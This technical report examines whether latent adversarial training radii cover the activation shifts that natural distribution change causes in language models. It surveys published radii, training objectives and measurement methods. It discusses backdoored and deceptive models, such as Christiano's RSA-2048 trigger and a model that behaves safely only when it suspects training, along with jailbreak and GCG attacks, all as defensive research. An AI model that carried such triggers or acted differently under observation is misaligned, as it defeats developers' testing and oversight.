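# Whether natural distribution shift keeps language-model activations within a bounded radius

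## What a bounded radius is meant to guarantee

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a neural network to keep behaving well when something disturbs its internal state. During training, an optimisation procedure called the adversary adds a disturbance to the numbers that make up this state. The disturbance can have any direction but only a limited size, and the adversary looks for the one that does the most harm. The developers then adjust the network until it behaves well despite the disturbance. AI safety researchers took up the method because they cannot test a model in every situation it will meet once deployed. They hope that an unfamiliar situation produces an internal state only modestly different from that of a familiar one. Whether they are right depends on how far real changes of input (a new subject, another language, a very long document, a task with tools) move the internal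 state, compared with the limit the developers set in training.

### Activations, length and adversarial training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer reads a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. In this report, an activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

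The text affects the later layers only through these vectors. If two texts gave the same activations for all their tokens at layer 4, layers 5 to 32 would compute the same output for both. So an adversary that edits activations at one layer can imitate the effect of a text that nobody has written.

The usual measure of such an edit is its Euclidean, or L2, length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Adding 0.1 to each of 4,096 numbers makes an edit of length 6.4, and so does adding 6.4 to just one of them. All points within a distance ε of an activation form a ball of radius ε around it.

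Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input rather than the activations. For an image classifier, the adversary changes the pixels of each training image within a small ball until the classifier errs, and training then corrects the error. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) states in passing a known weakness of the method, which is that it strengthens a model against the types of attack included in training. Text adds a further difficulty because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Activations are continuous, so the adversary can follow a gradient to perturb them.

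### From worst cases to the Surgeon

The proposal to attack a model from the inside came from concern about rare failures. In essays from 2018 and 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough when one failure may do irreversible damage, and that developers should look for guarantees about the worst case. His test case is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored when he wrote, and then behaves badly from that point on. An adversary that searches through inputs could not trigger this failure without first factoring the number, even if it understood the model completely.

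Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a dangerous input without producing one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) calls such a description a pseudo-input and quotes Christiano's two conditions for it. It must still be "easy enough" for a model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model does behave unacceptably, if one exists. "An input that contains X" is a fair description, but "a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because it assumes the failure that the adversary is supposed to find. "Unacceptable" is much narrower than "wrong" here, so an honest mistake is acceptable, as is doing nothing of interest.

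Hubinger added a weighting. His penalty multiplies the probability that the described situation comes up in deployment by the probability that the model misbehaves in it, so far-fetched descriptions count for little. He also showed that a good training record is, by itself, weak evidence of reliability. If we start with no opinion about a model's reliability (a uniform prior) and it behaves acceptably N times in training, the probability of at least one lapse in the next M steps is M/(N + M + 1), or about one half if deployment lasts as long as training. This assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, which is not true under distribution shift.

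Christiano had also suggested letting the adversary control part of the model's internal computation. The adversary would need to be strong enough to cause every failure that might occur naturally, but not so strong that no model could withstand it. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, turned this suggestion into a procedure with two parties. The Agent is the model being trained. The Surgeon watches the Agent process an input and searches for a change to its internal state that makes it perform badly. The developer then updates the Agent, treating the Surgeon's change as a constant, and repeats the process. With the RSA-2048 model, the Surgeon doesn't need to factor anything, because it can flip whatever switch inside the Agent controls whether it behaves well or badly. Jermyn compares the result to intrusive thoughts, in that the Surgeon forces a bad idea on the Agent and training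 builds safeguards against acting on it.

A Surgeon without limits always wins, though, and then training makes no progress. If the aim is a model that never outputs the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer towards that word. Jermyn would therefore keep it out of the last few layers. He would also let it change only a fraction of the numbers in a layer, perhaps a tenth, because a Surgeon that rewrites them all replaces the Agent's state. And he would cap the size of each change, because one extreme number can break the output in ways unrelated to safety. He expected developers to find the right limits by experimenting on small models, and perhaps to loosen them as the Agent became more robust.

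These reasons concern what makes training work. They do not include an estimate of how far deployment will move the Agent's activations, and a cap that suits training may be too small for deployment. A commenter under Jermyn's post noticed part of this problem. If the model registers the factors of RSA-2048 as one very large activation at one place in the network, a small cap on each activation would prevent the Surgeon from producing that state. The commenter proposed limiting the total change instead, measured in L1 length (the sum of the absolute changes) or L2 length, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. Another participant wanted to use the model's weights to set a ceiling on the cap, since the weights determine how large activations can grow.

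### The training objective

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wrote the idea down as an optimisation problem. They divide the model at the chosen layer into a first part *f*, which turns an input into activations, and a second part *g*, which turns activations into an output. With L2 length as the measure, the objective is

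$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x_i for a training input, y_i for the output the developers want, and δ_i for the adversary's edit. The loss 𝓛 grows as the output gets worse.

The formula's inner step keeps the weights fixed while the adversary looks for the edit δ to each example that makes the loss largest. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes δ by a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and, if δ has become longer than ε, shrinks it back to length ε. After a number of these steps, the outer step keeps the edit fixed and changes the weights so that the model produces y_i despite the edit. The search then starts again, because the updated model is vulnerable to different edits.

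*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, reports 16 inner steps for every four weight updates, with a radius of 6.0 in the residual stream. Its adversary tries to make a specific harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely.

Casper and colleagues want models that withstand shifts between development and deployment that developers cannot specify beforehand. Their examples are trojans (hidden triggers planted through the training data), jailbreaks, novel attacks and "black swans" (anomalies too rare to show up in testing). They say explicitly that they do not expect an intruder to edit a deployed model's activations. Most of their examples are designed by people. A natural distribution shift, which no attacker designed, is closest to a black swan, and success against jailbreaks is only indirect evidence that a model will withstand one.

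Casper and colleagues are optimistic because an adversary that edits activations has more freedom than one that writes prompts. Not every vector is a reachable activation, meaning one that some real input can produce. The adversary can also try unreachable ones, and in doing so it may find failures for which nobody has found the input. The drawback is that some of the training is wasted on states that will never occur. To limit this waste, they clip the edited activations so that every value stays within the range spanned by the current batch of training examples. Training then covers only the part of the ball that lies within that range.

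### The coverage claim

Suppose a deployed model reads a text unlike anything in its training, and the resulting activation *h* lies within ε of the activation f(x_i) for some training text x_i. The adversary could have produced *h* by editing f(x_i) during training, so the loss at *h*, measured against y_i, cannot exceed the maximum loss that training reduced. The coverage claim is that every activation in deployment lies in the ball around some training activation. If it holds, training has already reduced the maximum loss in a ball containing each of them. The claim has to hold for all the tokens of a text together, because later layers combine them, and with clipping it has to hold for the trimmed ball.

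Even full coverage gives a guarantee only about y_i, the output that suited the training text. A question about the adult dose of a drug and the same question about an infant might well produce neighbouring activations. A model that behaved identically throughout the ball would then answer both with the adult dose. The argument therefore works only if one behaviour is acceptable everywhere in the ball. That is plausible for broad properties, such as refusing to help with a weapon or not deceiving the user. Hubinger's notion of acceptability, which excuses honest mistakes, fits this condition far better than accuracy does.

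The formula also takes a true maximum, but sixteen gradient steps find a bad point that may not be the worst one. Very simple systems need no search. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) analyses a detector that raises an alarm when an activation's component along a fixed unit vector reaches a threshold, so the shortest edit that sets off the alarm is exactly as long as the gap between that component and the threshold. Layers 5 to 32 of a language model allow no such direct calculation. It is hard to know how much a weak search can miss, but there is reason to think it matters even at a small radius, because Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that minor shifts in activations can bring back unsafe replies in safety-trained models.

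LAT can also cover too narrow a range of misbehaviour. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier LAT methods construct one edit per step, aimed at a fixed harmful reply or along one direction that suppresses refusal. This repeatedly trains the model against much the same misbehaviour, while real jailbreaks elicit role-play, hypothetical scenarios, code and replies in other languages. Their method searches for several edits at once and rewards them for having different effects.

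Finally, the model has to behave well throughout every ball, but the outer step does not require this. It minimises a sum over training examples, which can be small even if the model fails seriously in a few balls. Chen and colleagues' formulation also scales every edit to the same length, so training uses only edits on the surface of the ball, and the developers have to check or assume that the model behaves well in the interior.

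It is an open question how much checking would be enough. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may stumble on inputs that adversarial training missed, or may search for them with more resources than the developers had. It also points out that an intelligent system might deliberately avoid catastrophic acts when it suspects it is in training. As catastrophic behaviour becomes rarer, finding even one instance by search can take too much compute.

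### Load and strength

Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk for a general safety audience, defends this kind of training by analogy with engineering. Builders often use a safety factor of, say, five, so that a building can carry five times the greatest load it should ever bear. Small edits to a model's activations or weights correspond to the extra load. A model that withstands stresses worse than those of deployment should withstand deployment.

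For LAT, the corresponding factor would be the radius divided by the largest distance between a deployment activation and its nearest training activation. At a radius of 6.0, a factor of five would require every deployment activation to be within 1.2 of at least one training activation.

An engineer can work out such a factor because occupancy sets the load, tests and calculation give the strength, and both are in the same unit. For a language model, someone would have to measure the largest natural displacement in the same model, at the same layer and using the same metric as the radius. They would also need evidence that the model withstands displacements up to that radius. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way, so developers may know that a model withstood some perturbations but may not know how large the natural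 shifts will be.

The analogy is also imperfect in a way that favours LAT. Adding weight to a beam always makes things worse, but the harm from an edit depends heavily on its direction. The adversary searches for the most damaging direction. A natural shift is not chosen to be harmful, so it may go much further than ε without doing damage. A factor below one would mean that the guarantee no longer held, but the model might still behave well.

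### What measurement could show

If natural shifts do keep activations inside the ball, its radius supplies the number missing from the safety-margin argument. It would still be uncertain whether the search was thorough enough and whether the trained behaviour suits the new text.

If natural shifts move activations far outside the radius, the objective sets no bound on what happens there. The model may still generalise well, but the evidence for that has to come from testing its behaviour. Jermyn wanted safety in environments "well outside of the training distribution", so the lack of a bound would affect the purpose of the method. Christiano's RSA-2048 model is the extreme case. A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* observed that a model could obfuscate its trigger so heavily that only arbitrarily large internal changes would make it respond as if it had seen the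 factors.

Distance may also be the wrong thing to measure. *TERM* (2026) proposes a jailbreak defence that rescales part of a model's residual activations, and shows that reversing the sign of that part moves the activations by twice the part's length without increasing their overall length. A limit on the internal change also does not by itself guarantee a small change in the output, unchanged token predictions or safe content. To bound the effect on the next token, the paper has to assume a limit on how strongly the later layers amplify a disturbance at every point along the way. Where amplification differs greatly between directions, a short displacement in one direction can change the model's behaviour while a long one in another leaves it unchanged, so a useful radius would have to vary with direction.

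## The radii used in training and what limits them

Published radii run from 0.05 to 6.0, but they are not directly comparable because they apply to different models and layers. Some limit the size of the edit to each token, while others seem to limit the size of the edit to a whole text. Comparing a radius with a natural shift requires knowing where the adversary made its edits, how the developers measured them, and why they did not use a larger radius.

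### Published radii

The radii for classifiers are among the smaller ones. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted three language models to tasks such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, and defended them against misleading tokens added to the end of the input. They tried several combinations of layer and radius and reported the best for each model: a radius of 1.0 at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5 at layer 8 of Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.5 at layer 4 of Pythia-1.4B. On Llama, LAT cut the success rate of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that improves the added tokens one replacement at a time, from 97% to 2%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98% to 95%.

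Developers of chat models have used larger values. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) want a model to answer questions about a confidential document without repeating its names, places and dates. Their adversary uses a radius of 2.0 and edits four layers, spread from about a fifth to nine tenths of the way through the network. They tuned the training by grid search, trying many combinations of settings, and used one configuration for three models from different companies.

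*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest radius, 6.0. Merzouk and colleagues train models to disagree with short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while an adversary pushes the models towards agreeing. They tuned the settings on Qwen3-8B and reused them on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. When they varied the radius, larger values always made jailbreaks less successful, but the gains beyond 1 were small. They chose 6 because it is well within the range where the exact value hardly matters. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* also has a radius of 6.0.

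Apart from the embedding layer, Merzouk and colleagues' adversary edits the same layers (8, 16, 24 and 30) as the adversary in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Sheshadri and colleagues found that editing several layers, each with its own limit, usually worked better than editing one. To remove trojans, they edited layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 instead. They chose the limits by training with a range of values and comparing the results. Casper and colleagues trained at several radii, rather than choosing one, and plotted the trade-off between ordinary and robust performance.

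A related method lets the adversary change the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token, before they reach the first layer. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) use a radius of 0.05 for six chat models. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trains GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and lets the adversary move each token by up to 5, 7.5 or 10% of the average embedding length in the current batch.

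| Source | Models | Where the adversary edits | Radius | How chosen | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 4, last 20 tokens | 1.0 | Best in a sweep | All 20 tokens together, going by the formula |
| He and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | Layer 8, last 20 tokens | 1.5 | Best in a sweep | As above |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Layer 4, last 20 tokens | 0.5 | Best in a sweep | As above |
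| Duddu and He | Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b, OLMo-2-7B | Four layers | 2.0 | Grid search | Not specified |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, then Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | Embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6.0 | Tuned on Qwen3-8B | Not specified |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3-8B | Layers 8, 16, 24, 30, prompt tokens only | A separate limit for each layer | Sweep | The whole prompt, going by the formula |
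| Fu and Wang | Six chat models | Embeddings | 0.05 | One value for all models | Each token |
| Elimadi | GPT-2 Small | Embeddings | 0.05 to 0.10 of the mean embedding length | Three preset values | Each token |

Only Elimadi's radii are relative to activation length. For the others, the relative radius depends on how long activations are at the edited layer. An edit of 2.0 is 50% of the length of an activation of length 4, but only 0.5% of one of length 400. Activations in the residual stream generally get longer with depth, so Duddu and He's 2.0 probably allows a smaller relative edit at their last layer than at their first.

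### One limit per token or one per text

Write δ_t for the edit to token t. A limit on each token and a limit on the whole block of edited tokens are

$$\|\delta_t\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\;\le\;\epsilon .$$

Suppose the radius is 1.0 and the adversary edits 20 tokens. If the limit applies to the whole block, the adversary can move every token equally by up to 1/√20 (about 0.22), or move one token by 1.0 and leave the other 19 alone. If the limit applies to each token, all 20 can move by 1.0, which moves the block as a whole by about 4.5.

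The gap grows with the square root of the number of tokens. This matters more for natural shifts than for many attacks, because a change of language or subject affects nearly every token. If a shift moved each of 500 tokens by 1.0, a per-token radius of 1.0 would contain it, but a radius for the whole block would have to be about 22, which is well above any in the table.

Fu and Wang and Elimadi state a per-token limit explicitly. He and colleagues write one limit for an edit that spans the last 20 tokens. If that limit applies to the whole edit, their three radii allow 0.22, 0.34 and 0.11 per token when the edit is spread evenly. Sheshadri and colleagues' formula likewise has one limit for the whole edit to an example at a given layer. These formulas don't establish how the limit is applied, because the code could shorten each token's edit separately even if the paper writes all the edits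 as one δ. Duddu and He use a radius of 2.0 and train on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. At full length, an evenly spread edit could be 2.0 per token if the limit applies to each token, or 0.04, smaller by a factor of 45, if it applies to the whole sequence.

Another form of LAT proposed by He and colleagues uses less compute and trains only a small correction to the activations. Its radii are 0.2 to 0.5, again over the last 20 tokens, but it is uncertain whether they limit L2 length. At each step, the adversary uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every number by the same amount. Researchers often pair such steps with a limit on each number rather than on the L2 length. A limit of 0.5 on each of its 4,096 numbers would let a Llama activation move by as much as 32 in L2 length. If the limit of 0.5 applied to the L2 length of the whole 20-token block, an edit of that size spread evenly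 across the tokens would move each activation by about 0.11.

The radius is zero for tokens that training doesn't edit. The standard LAT of He and colleagues edits only the last 20 tokens of reviews that are at least 100 tokens long, and Sheshadri and colleagues edit the prompt but not the reply. The coverage claim has to hold for every token in a text, so a shift that even slightly changes the 30th token's activation at the edited layer takes a 500-token review outside the region that training covered. Strictly, these models therefore have no guarantee against most natural shifts, however large the radius at the edited tokens. Robustness learned at some positions may well carry over to others, but that has to be tested.

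Editing several layers, by contrast, enlarges the region. The residual stream carries an edit at layer 8 forward, and the adversary can add to it at layers 16, 24 and 30. If the layers in between passed every edit on unchanged, Merzouk and colleagues' five edits of 6.0 could add up to 30 by layer 30. But the layers transform the edits, so this figure is only a rough indication. The coverage claim has to hold at only one layer, because if all the activations of a new text lie within the radius at layer 8, the adversary could have produced them there and made no further edits. A text outside the radius at layer 8 might still be within it at layer 24.

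### Whether the adversary reaches the edge of the ball

The radius limits how far the adversary can move, but a short search may stop well before that limit. The adversary in He et al. takes eight steps, each a fifth of the radius long. These add up to 1.6 times the radius, so it can reach the limit if it keeps to one direction. In their comparison method, which edits embeddings, ten steps of 0.005 add up to exactly the radius of 0.05.

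Duddu and He report that their adversary takes eight steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a radius of 2.0. With Adam, a common optimiser that changes each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, eight steps would move an activation of 4,096 numbers a distance of about 0.5. If the search began with no edit and the limit applied to each token, the adversary would stay well short of 2.0. Plain gradient steps could be longer or shorter, depending on the gradient. A training run's stated radius may therefore be larger than the distance its adversary explored.

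This might also partly explain Merzouk and colleagues' plateau. Their 16-step search may make little use of the space beyond a radius of 1, or jailbreak success may already be too low to fall much further. The difference matters for natural shifts because, if the search rarely goes beyond a distance of 1, using a radius of 6 hardly trains the model on activations 5 away from the training data.

As a partial check on the search, Elimadi compares the loss under a single-step attack with the loss under the full ten-step attack. He accepts a model only if the two differ by at most 0.10 nats, the unit of the model's prediction loss, because a large difference would suggest that the model resists only weak attacks. Four of his six adversarially trained models passed, but passing doesn't show that ten steps find the worst point in the ball.

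### What stops the radius from growing

The most obvious limit is that training with a large radius can make a model less capable. Elimadi tested his models on two tasks. In one, the model has to work out which of two people named in a sentence should be named next, and accuracy stayed above 99% at every radius. In the other, the model completes a span of years and should put its probability on years later than the starting year. The score, which is the probability on later years minus the probability on the rest, fell from 0.671 after ordinary training to 0.442 at the largest radius with the heavier of two weightings for the adversarial loss.

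The weighting mattered as much as the radius. A radius of 0.10 with a weight of 0.2 gave a score of 0.554, and a radius of 0.05 with a weight of 0.5 gave 0.559. The choice of test also matters, since the results on the task with names alone would suggest that a radius of 0.10 does no harm to the model's abilities. The feasible radius, the largest that a model can be trained against while keeping its ordinary abilities, therefore depends on the rest of the training recipe and on which abilities the developers test.

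The same radius can harm one model much more than another. Fu and Wang trained six models with a radius of 0.05 and compared their answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Before training, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each won about 91% of the comparisons. After training, Qwen won 77% and Mistral won 16%. One possible reason is that the models' embeddings differ in length, which would make a change of 0.05 much larger relative to one model's embeddings than to the other's. The number of training steps also matters. Merzouk and colleagues stopped at step 30 because Qwen3-8B began to lose ability after that.

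A second limit comes from texts that need different answers. In Sheshadri and colleagues' defence against jailbreaks, the adversary edits the model's activations on harmful requests, and the model learns to refuse them. The model also learns to answer unedited ordinary requests, or to keep its original answers to them. If the ball around a harmful request is large enough to contain the activations of a harmless one, the model would have to both refuse and help at the same point. No training can achieve this, because the later layers receive the same activations in both cases. This is a milder version of Jermyn's Surgeon who always wins. The adversary can succeed by turning one request into another, without pushing the last layer towards a forbidden word.

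Consistent with this, Merzouk and colleagues found that standard LAT increased refusals of harmless requests. They gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. The original model refused 53% of them, their own version refused 66%, and a version trained with standard LAT on harmful requests refused 99%. The balls around the harmful requests may have included nearby harmless ones, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this from refusal training that generalised too far.

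The first explanation, if right, is a serious problem for the coverage claim. A harmful request in Swahili might lie further from its English original than some harmless English request does. Any ball around the original large enough to contain the Swahili version would also contain the harmless request. More stable training or a better search would not help, because the problem comes from using a ball.

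Training can also become unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as hard to configure and list the size of the edits among the choices that mattered most, along with the dataset and the layers. They had to handle invalid numerical values during training and mix in ordinary fine-tuning to keep it stable. Combining LAT with R2D2, a method that trains on adversarial suffixes written in actual tokens, made training unstable. They do not report how much the radius contributed to these problems, so it is hard to say what radius would cause instability by itself.

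A radius that suits one layer or purpose may not suit another, so a developer who moves the adversary has to search for the radius again. Sheshadri and colleagues also combined LAT with a method for unlearning dangerous knowledge, which trains the model to turn its activations for dangerous text into a fixed random vector at one chosen layer. With this method, edits just before the chosen layer worked better than edits at the evenly spaced layers. When Merzouk and colleagues restricted the adversary to a single layer, edits at layers 8 to 16 reduced jailbreaks the most, and edits to the embeddings or the final layers reduced them much less.

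The largest radius that preserves a model's ability can be smaller than the task needs. In a password-checking task, He and colleagues used inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, to which the attacker added ten more. LAT on Pythia-1.4B preserved accuracy but reduced GCG's success rate only from 92% to 88%, while R2D2 reduced it to 4%. He and colleagues suggest that LAT transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt. Such a suffix may move activations beyond the radius, or it may move them in a direction that the adversary never tried in training. The study did not measure the distance.

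### A theorem about the radius

Training with a larger radius should make a model more robust, and Fu and Wang prove a version of this for a simplified model. They wanted to know why training against edits to embeddings protects a model against hostile text, which an attacker can change only by choosing different tokens.

Their model has to learn a rule from examples in its prompt. The prompt holds N pairs of an input vector x and a number y, where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, followed by a new input whose y the model must predict. The weights differ from prompt to prompt. An embedding matrix W first transforms each input. In training, the adversary may move the embedding of each example by up to ε. In the test, an attacker may move the last M example inputs, before they are embedded, by up to ρ each. The new input stays as it is. The expected error R under this attack satisfies

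$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The σ_i are the singular values of W, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors. Since the training radius ε appears only in the denominator, increasing it lowers the bound if everything else stays the same.

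Because the radius is raised to the fourth power, small radii change almost nothing and large ones change a lot. If σ_min is 1, a radius of 0.05 adds about 0.000006 to the denominator, while a radius of 2 raises it from 1 to 17. Whether a radius is large depends on the scale of the embedding matrix, which is another reason to prefer relative radii.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The model has one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different tokens. The inputs follow a normal distribution, the examples contain no noise, training starts from a special set of weights, and the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Training also minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself. Fu and Wang argue that the simplification is reasonable because language models also compute embeddings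 by multiplying with a matrix, and because earlier research found that linear attention shares properties with standard attention.

Even within these assumptions, the theorem does not identify a best radius, because the bound keeps falling as ε grows. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction, with W held fixed, the prediction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ε² once ε is large. At a very large radius, the model predicts almost zero whatever the examples show. No attacker can mislead such a model, but it is useless, and the bound does not reflect this because the model's error is a constant absorbed into the O(1) term. The theorem therefore gives a reason to raise the radius but does not account for the loss of ability that stops developers from doing so.

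The result is also hard to apply to natural shifts because it requires a value for ρ, the size of the change in the input. It covers edits to embeddings but not to middle layers. Fu and Wang's experiments on real models fix the radius ε at 0.05 and vary a penalty on the singular values, so they do not test how robustness changes with ε.

### How developers choose

None of the radii in the table comes from measuring how far natural shifts move activations. Most developers looked for a value that made attacks fail without hurting ordinary performance too much. Elimadi compared preset fractions of the embedding length, and Fu and Wang used one value throughout.

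A few design choices take account of real activations. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling distance, because some of the numbers in an activation vary much more than others, and found no clear difference in the results. In one unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues shaped the adversary's limit using activations for Harry Potter text and for a version stripped of its characteristic details, but they chose the limit's overall size by trying a range of values.

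Developers who choose a radius by attack success have little reason to cover natural shifts. On Merzouk and colleagues' plateau, a radius of 1 would have done nearly as well against jailbreaks as a radius of 6. If a new subject or language moved activations by 3, only the larger radius could cover the shift, but jailbreak tests would show little difference between the two.

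## How to measure displacement, starting with ordinary text

Published comparisons of natural displacement with a LAT radius are very hard to find. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025), a study of how well models handle reworded requests, comes closest.

Fu and Barez gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 requests, each in its original wording and in ten paraphrases. For each version, they recorded the last token's activation after layer 20 of 40, and a separate model scored the answer. On average, the paraphrase with the worst answer was farther from the original than two paraphrases of the same request were from each other. Answer quality also tended to fall more when the worst paraphrase was farther from the original (rank correlation 0.36). The paper therefore measures natural displacement in L2 length, and it also uses LAT. However, it shows the distances only in plots, does not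 compare them with a radius, and does most of its training on other models.

The study also lacks a control. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings but not the originals, so an original might lie further from any rewording, good or bad, than the rewordings do from one another. Measuring the distance from each original to all ten rewordings would show whether the worst ones are further away than the rest.

### Setting up the measurement

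The first step is to choose a layer that the adversary edited, because a radius means something different at every layer. If the adversary edited several, the earliest is a sensible starting point. Coverage at one of them is enough, and a given radius usually covers the most distribution shift where activations are shortest. Layer numbering needs care because some software counts the embeddings as layer 0 and some starts with the first transformer layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first token's activation has a length of 1.13 as an embedding and 19.92 one layer later, according to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026).

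LAT changes the model's weights, so it may move every activation, including those of the training texts. Both sets of activations should therefore come from the model after LAT. The measurement should use the token positions that the adversary edited, though whole texts raise further problems.

The reference set consists of the texts the adversary worked on, and it is far smaller than the body of text the model learned language from. For He and colleagues' film-review classifier, it is film reviews, and for a chat model defended against jailbreaks, it may be mostly harmful requests. A soup recipe is ordinary text, but it could be far from everything in either set.

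Before looking at any shifted text, the researcher should run the same procedure on new text of the same kind as the reference set, such as film reviews that the model has not seen. Suppose the radius is 1, the new film reviews lie at a distance of 3 from their nearest reference text, and legal documents lie at a distance of 3.2. The legal documents are outside the ball mainly because the radius is too small even for new film reviews, and the change of subject adds only 0.2 to the distance.

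Research on proving that a small model's behaviour cannot change within a given radius includes something like this control for embeddings. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbour, measured as the largest change in any one coordinate, which is never more than the L2 distance. The median is 0.106 and the minimum is 0.030, while the proofs use radii of 0.001 to 0.002. Replacing a token with its nearest neighbour therefore moves the embedding at least 15 times the largest of these radii. In the toy classifier of *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling with one letter missing, and a radius of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms.

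These models are tiny, and the radii are much smaller than those of LAT. A typo also changes only one place in a text, while the radius allows small changes everywhere at once. Still, a radius that doesn't cover a typo is hardly worth testing on a new language.

### Three measures of displacement

Write h(x) for the activation of text x at the chosen layer and position, x₁ to xₙ for the reference texts, and x′ for a new text. The three usual measures are

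$$d_{\text{pair}}=\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2,\qquad d_{\text{mean}}=\|\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{ref}}\|_2,\qquad d_{\text{NN}}=\min_i\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2 ,$$

where the bars stand for averages over all the new texts and all the reference texts.

Paired displacement, d_pair, requires two versions of the same content, such as a request and its translation. If the original is in the reference set, it is a candidate for the nearest neighbour, so the nearest-neighbour distance d_NN cannot be larger than d_pair. A paired displacement below the radius therefore establishes coverage at that token, but one above the radius doesn't rule coverage out, because another reference text may be closer.

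The mean shift, d_mean, is easy to compute but is a poor test of the coverage claim. If half of the new activations move by 5 in one direction and half by 5 in the opposite direction, the mean shift is zero. It can also be large even when coverage is good. A reference set with a small share of legal text may cover legal documents well, even though their average activation is far from the average of the whole set.

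The coverage claim requires the nearest-neighbour distance, d_NN, to be at most ε for every text in deployment, so it depends on the largest d_NN. If ε is 1.0 and one text in a hundred has a d_NN of 4, the claim fails even if the average is 0.8. Nearest-neighbour distances also shrink as the reference set grows, so the control and the shifted text need the same reference set.

Researchers sometimes measure the distance between whole distributions instead. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) contrasts an adversary that moves each example by at most ε with one that may switch to any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ε. In its simplest form, this distance is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. LAT trains against the first kind of adversary. A Wasserstein limit of 0.5 would also allow 1% of activations to move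 by 50 if the rest stayed still, and LAT offers no guarantee for the ones that moved. A small Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't show that all activations stay within the radius LAT trains on. Neither does a small mean shift, which can never exceed the Wasserstein distance.

### What distorts raw distances

Activations can grow substantially with depth. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, recorded activations while three models solved two-digit sums and products. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average length grew 8.8 times between layers 4 and 28, or about 9.5% per layer. In GPT-J and Pythia, two older models whose activations also have 4,096 numbers, lengths were 4.8 to 20.1 times larger. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows growth with depth in Gemma 2 2B. One likely reason is that each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream,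 so a later layer can outweigh what earlier layers wrote by adding something bigger, which is easier than erasing it.

Activation length also increases with model size, which is why *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) expresses every edit as a fraction of that length. Length seems to depend on numerical format too. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a length of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model compressed to four bits per weight, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models. If a developer trained in one format and a researcher measured displacement in the other, the comparison could be wrong by a factor of eight.

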